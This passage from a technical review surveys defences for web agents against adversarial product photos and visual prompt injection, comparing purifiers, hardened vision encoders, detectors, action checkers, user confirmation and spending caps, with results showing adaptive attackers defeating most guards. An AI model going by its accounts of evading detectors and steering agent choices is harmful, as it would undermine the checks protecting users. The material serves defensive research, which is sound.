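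A noise level that suits one picture may be too strong or too weak for another. Fu and colleagues' method, DiffCAP, adds noise in small steps and checks the vision encoder's output after each one. When two successive outputs are nearly the same, it stops adding noise and the generator rebuilds the picture. This took about 1.1 seconds per image, compared with 2.3 seconds for DiffPure.

The table compares DiffCAP with other defences on LLaVA-1.5, against attacks designed to make the model's answers as wrong as possible with a perturbation budget of 4/255. Caption scores measure how closely the model's captions match human-written ones, and can exceed 100. The text questions are about writing in photos. TeCoA and FARE are vision encoders trained to resist perturbations.

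| Defence | Captions, clean | Captions, attacked | Text questions, clean | Text questions, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 115.5 | 3.1 | 37.1% | 0.0% |
| JPEG with learned settings | 113.3 | 77.2 | 34.6% | 21.1% |
| DiffPure | 106.5 | 105.0 | 20.9% | 22.2% |
| DiffCAP | 120.4 | 116.9 | 28.3% | 28.9% |
| TeCoA | 88.3 | 35.3 | 20.7% | 9.3% |
| FARE | 102.4 | 40.9 | 27.6% | 10.9% |

DiffCAP restored the captions almost completely, but on clean pictures it eliminated nearly a quarter of the vision model's correct answers about text. DiffPure eliminated over two fifths. Losing a few letters may not spoil a caption, but it often makes a question about a sign unanswerable, and an agent comparing prices has the same problem.

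Fu and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, adding enough noise to an attacked image makes a classifier return to its original label. One condition is that the classifier still favours the right label when the clean image has the same amount of noise. This is a reasonable assumption for a photo of a dog, but it can easily fail for a line of small print, because noise strong enough to mask the perturbation also masks the print.

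*Fighting Fire with Fire* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) presents F3, a method that takes less computation and needs no image generator. F3 adds random noise to a copy of the picture and records which regions the model attends to. Zhang, Xie and colleagues found that noise moves the model's attention closer to its normal pattern, even when the answer stays wrong. F3 then adjusts the pixels of the original picture so that the model's attention to it resembles its attention to the noisy copy. The adjusted picture looks worse to a person, but the model often gives a better answer.

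On 1,000 questions about photos, an attack cut the score of the model InstructBLIP from 75.95 to 24.88, and F3 raised it to 54.74. On clean photos, F3 lowered the score by 12.7 points. In a separate comparison, DiffPure raised the score under attack to 61.64 and F3 raised it to 52.52, but DiffPure made the model 48 to 58 times slower, while F3 made it about four times slower. On another set of questions, F3 scored higher than DiffPure under attack (65.1% against 59.9%) and lowered the score on clean images by less (8.7 points against 19.2).

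### Purification on web pages

Lin and colleagues made the first study of diffusion purification for agents in November 2026, using a test protocol they call AgenticPure. Their agent ran on Qwen3-VL-8B and saw a 960-by-540-pixel shop page with five products, each with a photo, a price and a rating. The user asked for one of the products, and the attacker altered the photo of a different one. Unlike in Seip and Hein's shop, the task had a right answer, so the researchers could count how often the agent still found it.

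The attacker could change each colour value by up to 64 of the 255 steps, a change that is easy to see. Two people still identified the altered products at least as accurately as the originals. The researchers had hardened the perturbations to survive compression, resizing, noise and blur, without knowing which defence would be used.

The comparison paired each purifier with simple methods set to reduce clean accuracy by no more than the purifier did. JPEG compression at quality 10 kept 68.3% of choices correct under attack but reduced clean accuracy by 7.5 points, so the comparison used quality 60, which reduced it by 3.0 points.

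| Defence | Clean cost (points) | Correct under attack | Correct after a simulated upload | Seconds per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 60 | 3.0 | 40.0% | 68.3% | not given |
| Three-bit colour | 3.0 | 40.0% | 66.7% | not given |
| Noise, typically 8 steps | 2.5 | 33.8% | 65.8% | not given |
| Divide-and-Conquer, four steps | 3.0 | 85.0% | 90.8% | 1.05 |
| Divide-and-Conquer, 200 steps | 3.0 | 86.7% | 90.0% | 45.57 |
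| Divide-and-Conquer on a shrunken page | 16.5 | 80.8% | 80.0% | 0.29 |
| SSNI | 2.5 | 56.7% | 88.3% | 12.35 |
| DiffCAP | 1.0 | 31.7% | 60.0% | 0.57 |

Divide-and-Conquer is a diffusion purifier that adds more noise where the model's attention is strongest. With four denoising steps, the agent chose correctly on 85.0% of the 60 attacked pages, compared with at most 40.0% for the simple methods. Without a defence, the agent picked the attacker's product on 37 pages, so at most 38% of its choices were correct. Quality-60 JPEG therefore gave the agent very little protection.

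Sixty pages is a small sample, and the 95% interval for the 45-point gap runs from 30.8 to 55.8 points. But the gap was similar in two other tests. On 273 new pages, the purifier kept 83.2% correct and the best simple method 44.0%. On an agent running Qwen2.5-VL, the figures were 78.3% and 28.3%. The gap halved when the altered photo first went through the simulated upload, because the upload had already weakened the attack.

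The original Divide-and-Conquer software shrinks every picture to 256 by 256 pixels, the size its generator requires. On questions about text in photos, this lowered accuracy on unattacked images by 35.7 points. Lin's team instead cut the picture into overlapping tiles, cleaned each at full resolution and blended them together, which reduced the loss to 4.0 points. On a new set of 1,000 questions, the loss fell from 41.5 to 5.9 points.

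The 4.0-point figure takes a lot of computing because it comes from a majority vote over 20 purification passes. At 1.41 seconds each, these would take about 28 seconds if run one after another. Purification is random, so each pass produces a slightly different picture and sometimes a different answer. A typical single pass lowered the text score by 10.8 points. The shop result combined four passes, which took about 4.2 seconds, and the model also had to read all four pictures. A shopping task with 20 screenshots would then take almost a minute and a half longer, unless the passes ran in parallel. Seip and Hein predicted that diffusion would be too slow for an interactive agent, which seems true of the 200-step version but less so of the four-step one.

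Adapting the cleaning to each image did not help. Divide-and-Conquer worked about as well without its attention map. A purifier that applied one fixed noise level everywhere did nearly as well, with 83.3% of choices correct and a drop of 4.0 points on clean images. SSNI chooses a noise level for each image by estimating how disturbed it looks, but strong, smooth perturbations hardly changed the estimate, so it added too little noise. DiffCAP's stopping rule did even worse, and four alternative versions kept at most 35.0% of choices correct.

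Cleaning only the suspicious parts of the page doesn't preserve accuracy either. When Lin's team purified just the product photos, at a slightly stronger setting, accuracy on unattacked pages fell about as much as when they purified the whole page. The agent makes its choice from those photos, so both the attack and the cleaning affect the choice through them.

### When the attacker knows the defence

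Lin and colleagues also ran adaptive attacks on their shop pages:

| Defence | Pages | Correct, attacker unaware | Correct, attacker aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divide-and-Conquer, four steps | 60 | 87.5% | 57.5% |
| The same with stronger noise | 60 | 89.2% | 80.8% |
| One fixed noise level | 60 | 85.0% | 50.8% |
| JPEG, quality 60 | 60 | 40.0% | 8.3% |
| Noise, typically 16 steps | 60 | 39.6% | 12.1% |
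| SSNI | 20 | 45.0% | 30.0% |
| DiffCAP | 20 | 25.0% | 10.0% |

The figures for unaware attackers differ slightly from those above because they come from a wider set of images. When the agent had only simple defenses, an informed attacker left it doing worse than the 20% it would get by choosing at random. The purifiers worked better. The version with stronger noise lost only 8.4 points to an informed attacker, but its loss on clean images was higher, at 5.3 points.

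Even these results may overstate how well the purifiers work. Attacking a purifier takes a lot of computing, and a longer attack on 20 pages lowered accuracy by another 15 points for the fixed noise level and 2.5 points for the four-step purifier. The researchers did not run the longer attack on the version with stronger noise, so its 80.8% is the least certain figure in the table.

In another respect, the test was harsher than real life, because the informed attacker prepared an image for the exact page on which the agent would see it, which a seller can't do. Nobody in these studies built one photo to beat a diffusion purifier on many different pages. Seip and Hein did something close to this for JPEG, since their 53.3% covers different positions and competing products.

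Partial knowledge also helps an attacker, and an unusual setting protects an agent only until attackers prepare for it. In the test on photos containing text, Lin's team used a budget of 8/255 and hardened some images against JPEG qualities from 60 to 95. A defender who compressed at quality 20 kept 66.9% of answers correct, but that fell to 57.1% when the attacker added an image prepared for qualities down to 10.

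Earlier purifiers also did well in their developers' own adaptive tests, but those tests used smaller perturbations. Fu and colleagues report that with perturbations of 8/255, informed attackers reduced DiffCAP's caption score on LLaVA-1.5 only from 122.2 to 114.9. F3 scored higher against informed attackers (60.23) than against uninformed ones (54.92) on the same LLaVA model, but Zhang and colleagues gave the informed attacker 8 steps and the uninformed attacker 16. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how much knowing about F3 would help an attacker.

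### Training the vision encoder to resist

Cleaning leaves the weakness in the model. Adversarial training tries to remove it by attacking the model throughout its training. For each picture $x$ with a question $p$ and correct answer $y$, the software searches for the perturbation that most increases the model's error $L$. It then adjusts the model's weights $\theta$ to reduce that error:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,p,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L(\theta;\,x+\delta,\,p,\,y)\Big]$$

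The inner maximum represents the attacker and the outer minimum represents the defender. Every training step includes a small attack, so training takes a lot of compute. The protection is also designed for a chosen budget $\epsilon$, so a model trained at 4/255 won't necessarily withstand an attack at 16/255.

Most developers would rather not retrain a whole VLM. TeCoA and FARE retrain only CLIP, the encoder in many VLMs, and then put it back. According to *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026), this is a cost-effective way to gain robustness, but adversarial training often lowers accuracy on clean pictures. In the LLaVA figures above, FARE lowered the clean caption score from 115.5 to 102.4 and the text score from 37.1% to 27.6%, and attacks still removed more than half of what remained.

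That table makes the purifiers look better than they are compared with the hardened encoders. The attackers could calculate gradients through the whole model, including its hardened encoder, but didn't know about the purifiers.

A replacement encoder must also produce vectors close to the old ones, or the language model can't interpret them. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, argue that this requirement limits how robust the encoder can become. They dropped the requirement and trained LLaVA to use encoders that other researchers had hardened on very large collections of images and captions. Under strong attacks, this raised caption scores by 28 points on average and question-answering accuracy by 11.7%, compared with encoders that had to match CLIP. Continuing the adversarial training on the combined model added another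 1.9 points for captions and 4.3% for questions.

The effect of adversarial training depended on the vision encoder the model started with. When Malik and colleagues applied it to a LLaVA model with an ordinary encoder, the model became worse on both clean and attacked pictures. The encoders that worked well had learned from attacks on pictures paired with text, while those hardened only to classify photos transferred poorly. Size alone didn't explain which encoders worked well. A company that wants a robust agent may therefore have to choose its vision encoder before it trains anything else.

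Malik's team also tried making random changes to the image at the moment of use, which raised an ordinary model's performance under attack from near zero to about the level of the hardened models. They call this a black-box test, but it is grey-box in the sense used here because the attacker knew the model's weights and lacked only the details of the image changes. Results from Lin's team suggest that much of the benefit could disappear once attackers learn those details.

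Unlike cleaning, a hardened encoder adds no waiting time and doesn't need to be kept secret. It might also help against attacks on a model's attention, since Malik and colleagues found that perturbations do most of their damage through the encoder. But their tests cover captions, questions and jailbreaks, and those of Fu's team cover captions, questions and classification. Neither study tested a hardened encoder in an agent that has to choose among products or click on a page. Seip and Hein ask developers of open models such as Qwen3-VL to show that their models can resist this kind of attack, for example through adversarial training.

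### How to judge a purification claim

Most agents see far more clean pages than attacked ones, so a small clean cost can outweigh a large gain. Let $c$ be the clean cost, $R_d$ the accuracy under attack with the defence, and $R_u$ the accuracy under attack without it. If all mistakes are equally harmful, the defence reduces mistakes only when the share of attacked pages exceeds

$$a^*=\frac{c}{c+(R_d-R_u)}$$

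For the four-step purifier in Lin's shop, $c$ is 3.0 points, $R_d$ is 85.0% and $R_u$ is at most 38.3%. The break-even share of doctored pages is therefore about 6% or lower, which is still high. But a purchase arranged by an attacker may do more harm than an ordinary mistake, and if it does ten times as much, the break-even share falls to about 0.6%. The estimate of $c$ is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from −0.3 to 6.5 points, and on new pages $c$ was only 1.0 point.

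A low attack success rate doesn't prove that the agent works again. After JPEG compression, agents in Seip and Hein's shop chose the attacker's product about a fifth of the time, which could mean either that they had recovered their normal preferences or that they could no longer tell the products apart. Distinguishing these two cases requires tasks with a right answer.

Those tasks should include small text at the size the agent sees. Divide-and-Conquer would seem harmless if its developers measured only the 3.0-point loss on shop pages, where the answer depends on the photos. A single pass loses over three times as many points on pictures with text, and an agent often has to read a delivery date or a price as well as look at a photo of a lamp.

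The ranking of defenses can reverse with the strength of the attack. On photos containing text, with perturbations limited to 8/255, DiffCAP kept 60.6% of answers correct in Lin's test, compared with 22.8% for an undefended model. Against the visible, hardened perturbations on shop pages, it was no better than simple compression. Methods that need little compute did poorly in most of the shop-page study, but they kept 95.0% to 96.7% of choices correct when the researchers used Seip and Hein's original attack. A shop that expects only faint, unhardened perturbations may not need a diffusion model.

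Anyone who claims a defence works should also state what the attacker knew. If the informed attacker has a smaller budget or stops after a short search, a high score may only mean that the attack was weak. Agents built on public software are especially exposed, because anyone can look up their cleaning step and practise against it. For these agents, the 8.3% that JPEG kept against an informed attacker is a better guide than the 40.0% it kept against an uninformed one.

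## Can filters and limits on the agent stop what cleaning misses?

Many defences leave the image unchanged and check the page or the agent's planned actions for signs of an attack. Developers can also assume that some attacks will succeed and limit what a misled agent can do.

### Filters that look for words

A text filter can't detect an adversarial perturbation in a photo, because the perturbation contains no words. The main exception is when the agent relies on a captioning model, since a false caption is text that the filter can scan.

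*WAInjectBench* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested filters on 298 captions from the VWA-Adv attack. Five filters working together caught 40.4% of the 94 captions that contained an explicit instruction, but only 8.3% of the 204 that didn't. A caption that gives the wrong material or price for a lamp looks like any other caption, so a filter would have to compare it with the photo to detect the error.

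Phrasing matters for ordinary text too. One of the filters, PromptArmor, uses GPT-4o to check whether a passage contains a malicious instruction. It caught 70.2% of a set of malicious posts, but only 35.7% after the researchers reworded them to avoid direct instructions.

### Detectors that look at the picture

Image detectors at least receive the perturbation. The table shows how often four detectors raised an alarm on perturbed and clean images. GPT-4o answers whether an image looks malicious. JailGuard makes several slightly changed copies of the image and raises an alarm if a model's answers about them differ too much. The combined detector raises an alarm whenever any of five image detectors does. The figures for SnapGuard come from its developers, who followed the same benchmark.

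| Detector | Perturbed photo | Page containing such a photo | WebInject page | Clean photo | Clean page |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| JailGuard | 13.1% | 3.5% | 5.4% | 3.1% | 5.0% |
| Five detectors combined | 28.9% | 12.0% | 12.8% | 4.4% | 16.8% |
| SnapGuard | 75% | 13% | 53% | 4% | 14% |

On whole pages, the combined detectors raised alarms more often on benign pages than on pages containing a perturbation, so an alarm is not evidence of a perturbation. The same detectors caught 84% to 100% of screenshots with visible attacks, such as pop-ups and malicious comments.

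Training a detector on perturbed pages doesn't easily fix this. WAInjectBench trained one on screenshots from VWA-Adv, and it flagged 20% of clean screenshots. Detectors with few false alarms usually recognised only the attack they had been trained on.

*SnapGuard* does better on some perturbations. Part of it measures how much the level of detail varies across a picture. If $s_i$ is how abruptly the brightness changes at pixel $i$, and the picture has $N$ pixels, the measure is the variance:

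$$\phi=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i s_i^2-\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_i s_i\Big)^2$$

A busy shop page has both flat areas and sharp edges, so $\phi$ is high. SnapGuard treats an unusually low value as suspicious, with a threshold meant to flag at most 5% of clean images. It also runs text recognition on both the original screenshot and a copy with the near-white areas inverted, which can reveal faint lettering. It then searches the text for phrases such as requests to click a link or enter a password.

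SnapGuard caught 75% of perturbed photos on their own but only 13% of pages containing them, probably because it measures variance over the whole picture and a thumbnail contributes little to the variance of a full page. It also flagged 14% of clean pages by mistake, so it was no more likely to flag a page with a perturbed photo than a clean one.

The 53% for WebInject looks more promising, but the clean screenshots in this test came from other websites, not from the same pages before the attack. Plain page design may therefore have caused some of the alarms. In a later test by Zhang and colleagues, plain borders around the screenshots were enough to push most pages below the threshold.

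### Three defences against one altered photo

Han and colleagues tested WebMirage against three defences. *WebSentinel* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines the page's code for injected content. A consistency check from Wu's team captions each image separately and compares the caption with the agent's own interpretation. *WebGuard* (Zheng, Liao and colleagues, 2025) rates the risk of each action before the browser carries it out.

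| Defence | WebMirage success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9% | 100% |
| WebSentinel | 86.5% | 98.6% |
| Consistency check | 90.5% | 92.5% |
| WebGuard | 91.9% | 100% |

Despite WebSentinel's weak result, its paper reports that it caught 99.2% of WebInject pages and raised an alarm on only 0.3% of the same pages before the attack. GPT-4o, working from screenshots of the attacked pages, caught 0.1%. WebSentinel examines a page's code rather than its pixels. It first picks out parts of the code that attackers often use, such as forms, comments and pop-ups, and then a language model judges whether each part fits the purpose of the page. It catches WebInject by finding the script that the attack needs to repaint the page.

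A seller doesn't need a script to deliver the altered photo. It is an ordinary image file where the shop expects one, and the code around it is the same as for every other product. WebSentinel is therefore a good defence against a website owner who uses WebInject's method, but it offers little protection against a seller who uploads an altered photo to an honest site.

The consistency check is meant to catch photos that the agent has misidentified. WebMirage only has to make the agent choose one guitar over the others, which can happen even if the agent correctly identifies it as a guitar. Two accurate descriptions of the photo would agree, so the check would pass it. In Han's test, the check lowered clean accuracy by 7.5 points and the attack's success by only 1.4.

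### Checks on the next action

WebGuard made no difference in Han's test because it rates actions by their consequences. To build it, Zheng and colleagues had people rate 4,939 actions on 193 websites. Following a link is rated safe, adding an item to a cart low-risk, and posting a public review high-risk. Clicking the attacker's lamp has the same kind of consequence as clicking the lamp the user would have preferred, so both get the same rating.

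A risk check is more useful later, when the agent is about to pay. Zheng's team designed WebGuard to pause the agent when an action exceeds a risk level the user has chosen. The user can then approve, reject or change the action. But a model has to recognise the risky action first. General-purpose models recognised fewer than 60% of the high-risk actions. A smaller model that the team trained to do this recognised 76%, so about one in four would still go through without the user's approval.

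In *When Actions Go Off-Task*, Ning, Jones and colleagues (2026) instead compare each action with the user's request. Their system, DeAction, accepts an action that serves the user's instruction, has no unauthorised or unwanted consequences, and plausibly helps to complete the task. A language model first approves obvious steps, such as opening an email program to send an email. For less clear actions, it looks for injected instructions in the screenshot, works out what the action would do, predicts the result and compares that result with the request. If DeAction rejects an action, it sends the agent an explanation of the problem, and the agent can propose another action.

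On a benchmark of 2,264 actions, the best version of DeAction caught 76.8% of the 1,000 that people had judged misaligned. Its precision of 89.9% implies that it also wrongly flagged about 86 of the other 1,264, or 7%. In live tests with injected instructions, DeAction reduced attack success by more than 90% without lowering the agents' success on ordinary tasks.

These results don't apply to a doctored lamp photo. Ning and colleagues' definition requires only that an action be a genuine attempt to advance the task, even if a better action is available. Clicking on any suitable lamp meets that standard, so even a perfect version of DeAction would probably accept the click. DeAction would be much more likely to stop an image that made the agent run a program or post a review.

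DeAction also bases its judgement on the screenshot, which would include the altered photo. In tests by Wu's team, an attacker who targeted both the agent and its evaluator did better than one who attacked an agent with no evaluator. Ning's team did not test DeAction against an image built to mislead it.

### What happened when attackers knew the defence

Zhang and colleagues compared many of these defences in AdaptiveVPI, their November 2026 benchmark of legible pop-ups. The pop-ups look like ordinary notices, such as a message that the user's session has expired, and the harmful destination appears only in the page's code. The success rates below count compromises, cases where the agent did what the attacker wanted.

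When attackers knew how the defence worked, their average success rate was 91.99% across 11 defence configurations for browser-use agents and 91.87% across 10 for computer-use agents, which receive only a screenshot. Without any defence, the standard pop-ups succeeded in 89.3% and 92.0% of runs, respectively. On average, then, attackers who knew the defence succeeded about as often as the standard pop-ups did with no defence in place.

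These rates show that a good result against a fixed set of attacks can be weak evidence that a defense works. They don't estimate how often an altered photo would succeed, because the benchmark excluded pixel perturbations.

| Defence | Browser-use, standard | Browser-use, adaptive | Computer-use, standard | Computer-use, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WARD, larger version | 87.0% | 92.0% | 91.5% | 96.1% |
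| SnapGuard | 15.9% | 80.6% | 24.3% | 78.3% |
| DeAction | 70.4% | 74.1% | 60.9% | 88.3% |
| Warning from VPI-Bench | 89.4% | 96.7% | 96.5% | 99.1% |
| Examples in the prompt | 90.9% | 95.2% | 36.9% | 69.8% |

The most striking failure is WARD, a small guard model that Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained on about 177,000 examples. It receives the user's task, the page's code and a screenshot. They also trained it against an attacker who kept rewriting malicious text to get past it. In their own tests, it caught every attack in four outside benchmarks, and the larger version raised false alarms on only 0.25% of 7,605 steps of ordinary browsing.

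Zhang's team confirmed that WARD stops pop-ups that openly state a harmful request: no attack succeeded on the pages taken from VPI-Bench. WARD barely helped against the team's own ordinary-looking pop-ups, even before the attacker adapted. It seems to have learned to recognise openly malicious wording, which these pop-ups avoid. Cao's tests didn't cover perturbed photos.

Retraining WARD on the new pop-ups reduced their success to zero. But the retrained version also flagged more harmless pop-ups, apparently because it had learned to treat pop-ups in general as suspicious. The share of harmless pop-ups it flagged rose from 1.1% to 38.9% on computer-use agents and from 1.1% to 76.7% on browser-use agents.

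Warnings in the agent's prompt did no better. Zhang's team tried three that told the agent to ignore pop-ups or any instruction that conflicts with the user's request, and none lowered the success rate of the standard pop-ups. Worked examples of an agent refusing such requests helped the computer-use agent considerably, but not the browser-use agent. A warning about instructions seems even less likely to help with a perturbed photo, because the agent would have to notice that its own preference for one lamp was suspicious.

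One limit of the test is that the agents ran on Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model that obeyed most of the pop-ups when undefended. A more resistant model would obey fewer of them even without a defense. Zhang's team also used Qwen3-VL-8B inside DeAction, instead of the stronger models that Ning's team had tested. The weaker model may partly explain why DeAction raised false alarms in 43 of 60 harmless runs with the browser-use agent, compared with 5 of 60 with the computer-use agent.

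### Random labels for page elements

Han's team also designed a defence specifically against WebMirage. The attack has to make the model output the label of the attacker's item, so the team replaced the usual short labels with new six-character codes at every step. On 630 shopping tasks, the attack's average success rate across five models fell from 93.8% to 11.7%.

The agents' accuracy on clean tasks fell from 100% to 15.9%, so much of the apparent protection may come from breaking the agents. With LLaVA-1.5, the attack succeeded in 11.8% of cases and the agent completed 10.8% of clean tasks. With MiniCPM-o, the figures were 5.5% and 5.3%. If these models could rarely reproduce any code correctly, the altered photo may still have caused them to output the attacker's code in most of the cases where they did.

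Training models to use random codes might restore their accuracy, but Han and colleagues leave open whether the protection would survive that training. Random codes also don't apply to agents that click by coordinates, and they would probably do little against Seip and Hein's photos, which don't target a particular label.

### False alarms when attacks are rare

A detector with a low false-alarm rate can still be wrong almost every time it raises an alarm. If $\pi$ is the share of pages with an attack, $r$ the share of those that the detector catches, and $f$ the share of clean pages that it flags, then

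$$\frac{\text{false alarms}}{\text{true alarms}}=\frac{(1-\pi)f}{\pi r}$$

Suppose one page in 10,000 contains an attack, and the detector catches every attack but flags 1% of clean pages. It would raise one true alarm and about 100 false ones for every 10,000 pages. The attack rate here is only an illustration, because nobody knows the real share of pages with perturbed images.

At WARD's false-alarm rate of 0.25%, there would be 25 false alarms for each true one, again assuming it missed nothing. The combined image detectors in WAInjectBench caught 12.8% of WebInject pages and flagged 16.8% of clean ones, which would mean about 13,000 false alarms for each true one.

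False alarms also accumulate over a task. If an agent takes 20 screenshots and each has an independent 1% chance of being flagged by mistake, about 18% of ordinary tasks will have at least one false alarm ($1-0.99^{20}\approx 0.18$). Checking each part of a page separately has the same effect. Liu and colleagues calculate that text filters that flag 2.48% of harmless comments would flag about 15.5% of harmless pages, since the pages in their data had 6.7 comments on average.

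Requiring several detectors to agree reduces false alarms but can also remove the protection. When the same team counted an image as malicious only if most of the image detectors flagged it, false alarms and detection of both WebInject pages and perturbed product photos all fell to zero.

Whether 100 false alarms are acceptable depends on how much each one disrupts the user and what the true alarm prevents. If the user spends ten seconds on each, the 100 take about 17 minutes. That may be worthwhile to stop a thief from emptying a bank account, but hardly to avoid buying a slightly worse lamp. The disruption is much greater if every alarm ends the task.

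### Asking the user first

Some limits work even when the model is completely fooled, because ordinary software enforces them outside the model. The most familiar is a rule that the user must confirm certain actions. Suppose an attack fools the agent with probability $h$, the software asks for confirmation with probability $c$, and the user approves the harmful action with probability $u$. The chance of harm is

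$$P(\text{harm})=h\,\big[(1-c)+c\,u\big]$$

Suppose an attack makes the agent try to send private files to a stranger 90% of the time, and the user would approve this only 5% of the time when asked. If a model decides when to ask and recognises 76% of risky actions, as Zheng's did, the chance of harm is about 25%. If a fixed rule requires confirmation for every outgoing file, the chance falls to 4.5%. A fixed rule is therefore safer than a model's judgement for actions that software can identify with certainty, such as payments.

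Confirmation gives much less protection when the agent chooses the wrong lamp, because the user asked for a lamp and the confirmation screen shows one at a plausible price. If the user approves it 90% of the time, the chance of harm is still 81%, even though the software always asks. To notice the mistake, the user would need to compare the lamp with the alternatives the agent rejected, which is the work they wanted to avoid. The details on the screen should at least come from the shop's own records, since a misled agent may describe the wrong lamp as the best match.

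When Google released a computer-use version of Gemini in 2025, its documentation described a safety signal that can accompany a proposed action and requires the application to ask the user before continuing. Anthropic advises developers to put the confirmation check before each action, not each turn.

Approval requests take the user's time and attention. Under Zheng and colleagues' scheme, a cautious user can ask to approve even low-risk actions, but then has to approve every item added to a cart. People who see many harmless requests may start approving them without reading, which raises $u$ for the harmful ones as well.

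### Limiting accounts, sites and spending

An agent can't leak an inbox it can't access. When Anthropic released computer use in 2024, it advised developers to run the agent in a virtual machine with minimal privileges, keep login details away from it and limit it to a list of approved websites. A shopping agent could use a separate browser profile with access to only one shop. A fresh profile and session for each task would also remove influence left in the conversation or in cached model state.

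This restriction prevents the worst outcomes of a hijacked shopping trip, such as stolen email or a changed password elsewhere. It doesn't protect the shop account, where a misled agent could still change the delivery address or post a review unless the shop offers accounts with fewer permissions. It also rules out useful tasks, because an agent without access to the user's email can't find the receipt for the last lamp or check when a delivery is due.

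An approved list of sites works best when an attack has to send the agent to another site. In AdaptiveVPI, the sign-in forms, permission pages and malicious files were all at addresses the attacker controlled. A browser could have blocked them by checking each address against an approved list, without judging the pop-up, though Zhang's team did not test this. The list has to cover downloads and form submissions as well as page visits.

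The approved shop can still display a malicious seller's photo, and the purchase takes place entirely on that shop's site. The site may also show other companies' advertisements, although the browser can refuse to follow their links. The restriction also makes the agent less useful, because an agent that may visit only three shops can't find a better price at a fourth.

A spending cap limits the loss in each transaction or over a day. The bank, card issuer or payment service has to enforce it, because a cap written only in the agent's prompt can fail when the model is fooled. A $50 cap would stop an agent from buying a $2,000 laptop, but not from making the $3 payment requested on the fake documentation site that Zscaler found.

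A spending cap would also fail to stop most manipulated choices. If the agent buys the attacker's lamp for $38 when the best one costs $25, the shopper loses $13 and the cap never applies. A seller who gains $10 from each of 1,000 such purchases makes $10,000, while no single shopper has lost enough to investigate. A lower cap would reduce these losses but also block more purchases that users want.

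### Keeping web content out of the plan

A developer can also separate the model that plans from the model that processes web pages. The planner receives the user's request but no web content, and writes a list of permitted steps: search for desk lamps, compare the results, choose one under $40 and go to checkout. The other model examines the pages but can return only an answer in a fixed form, such as a product number or a price. Software checks the answer's form before carrying out the next step.

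Under this design, a perturbed photo might corrupt the product number, but it couldn't add a step that runs a program or sends an email. The separation has to be strict, because if the page-reading model can pass free text to the planner, that text may include an attacker's instruction. Comparing each step with the original plan could catch some of the remaining deviations.

This design makes the agent less flexible. Real websites often require steps that nobody could plan without seeing the page, such as closing a cookie notice or choosing a different size because the first has sold out. Whenever the planner's next step depends on what happened on the page, the developer must either define another permitted kind of answer or let some untrusted content reach the planner. Running two models also takes more time and computing power.

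The attacker's lamp is still a valid answer to the planner's query. For requests that don't depend on appearance, the developer could withhold the photos and let the agent compare only text and prices. A pixel perturbation then couldn't affect the choice, though a seller could still write a misleading description. If the user wants a lamp that matches the curtains, the agent needs the seller's photos, so a perturbation could still affect the choice.
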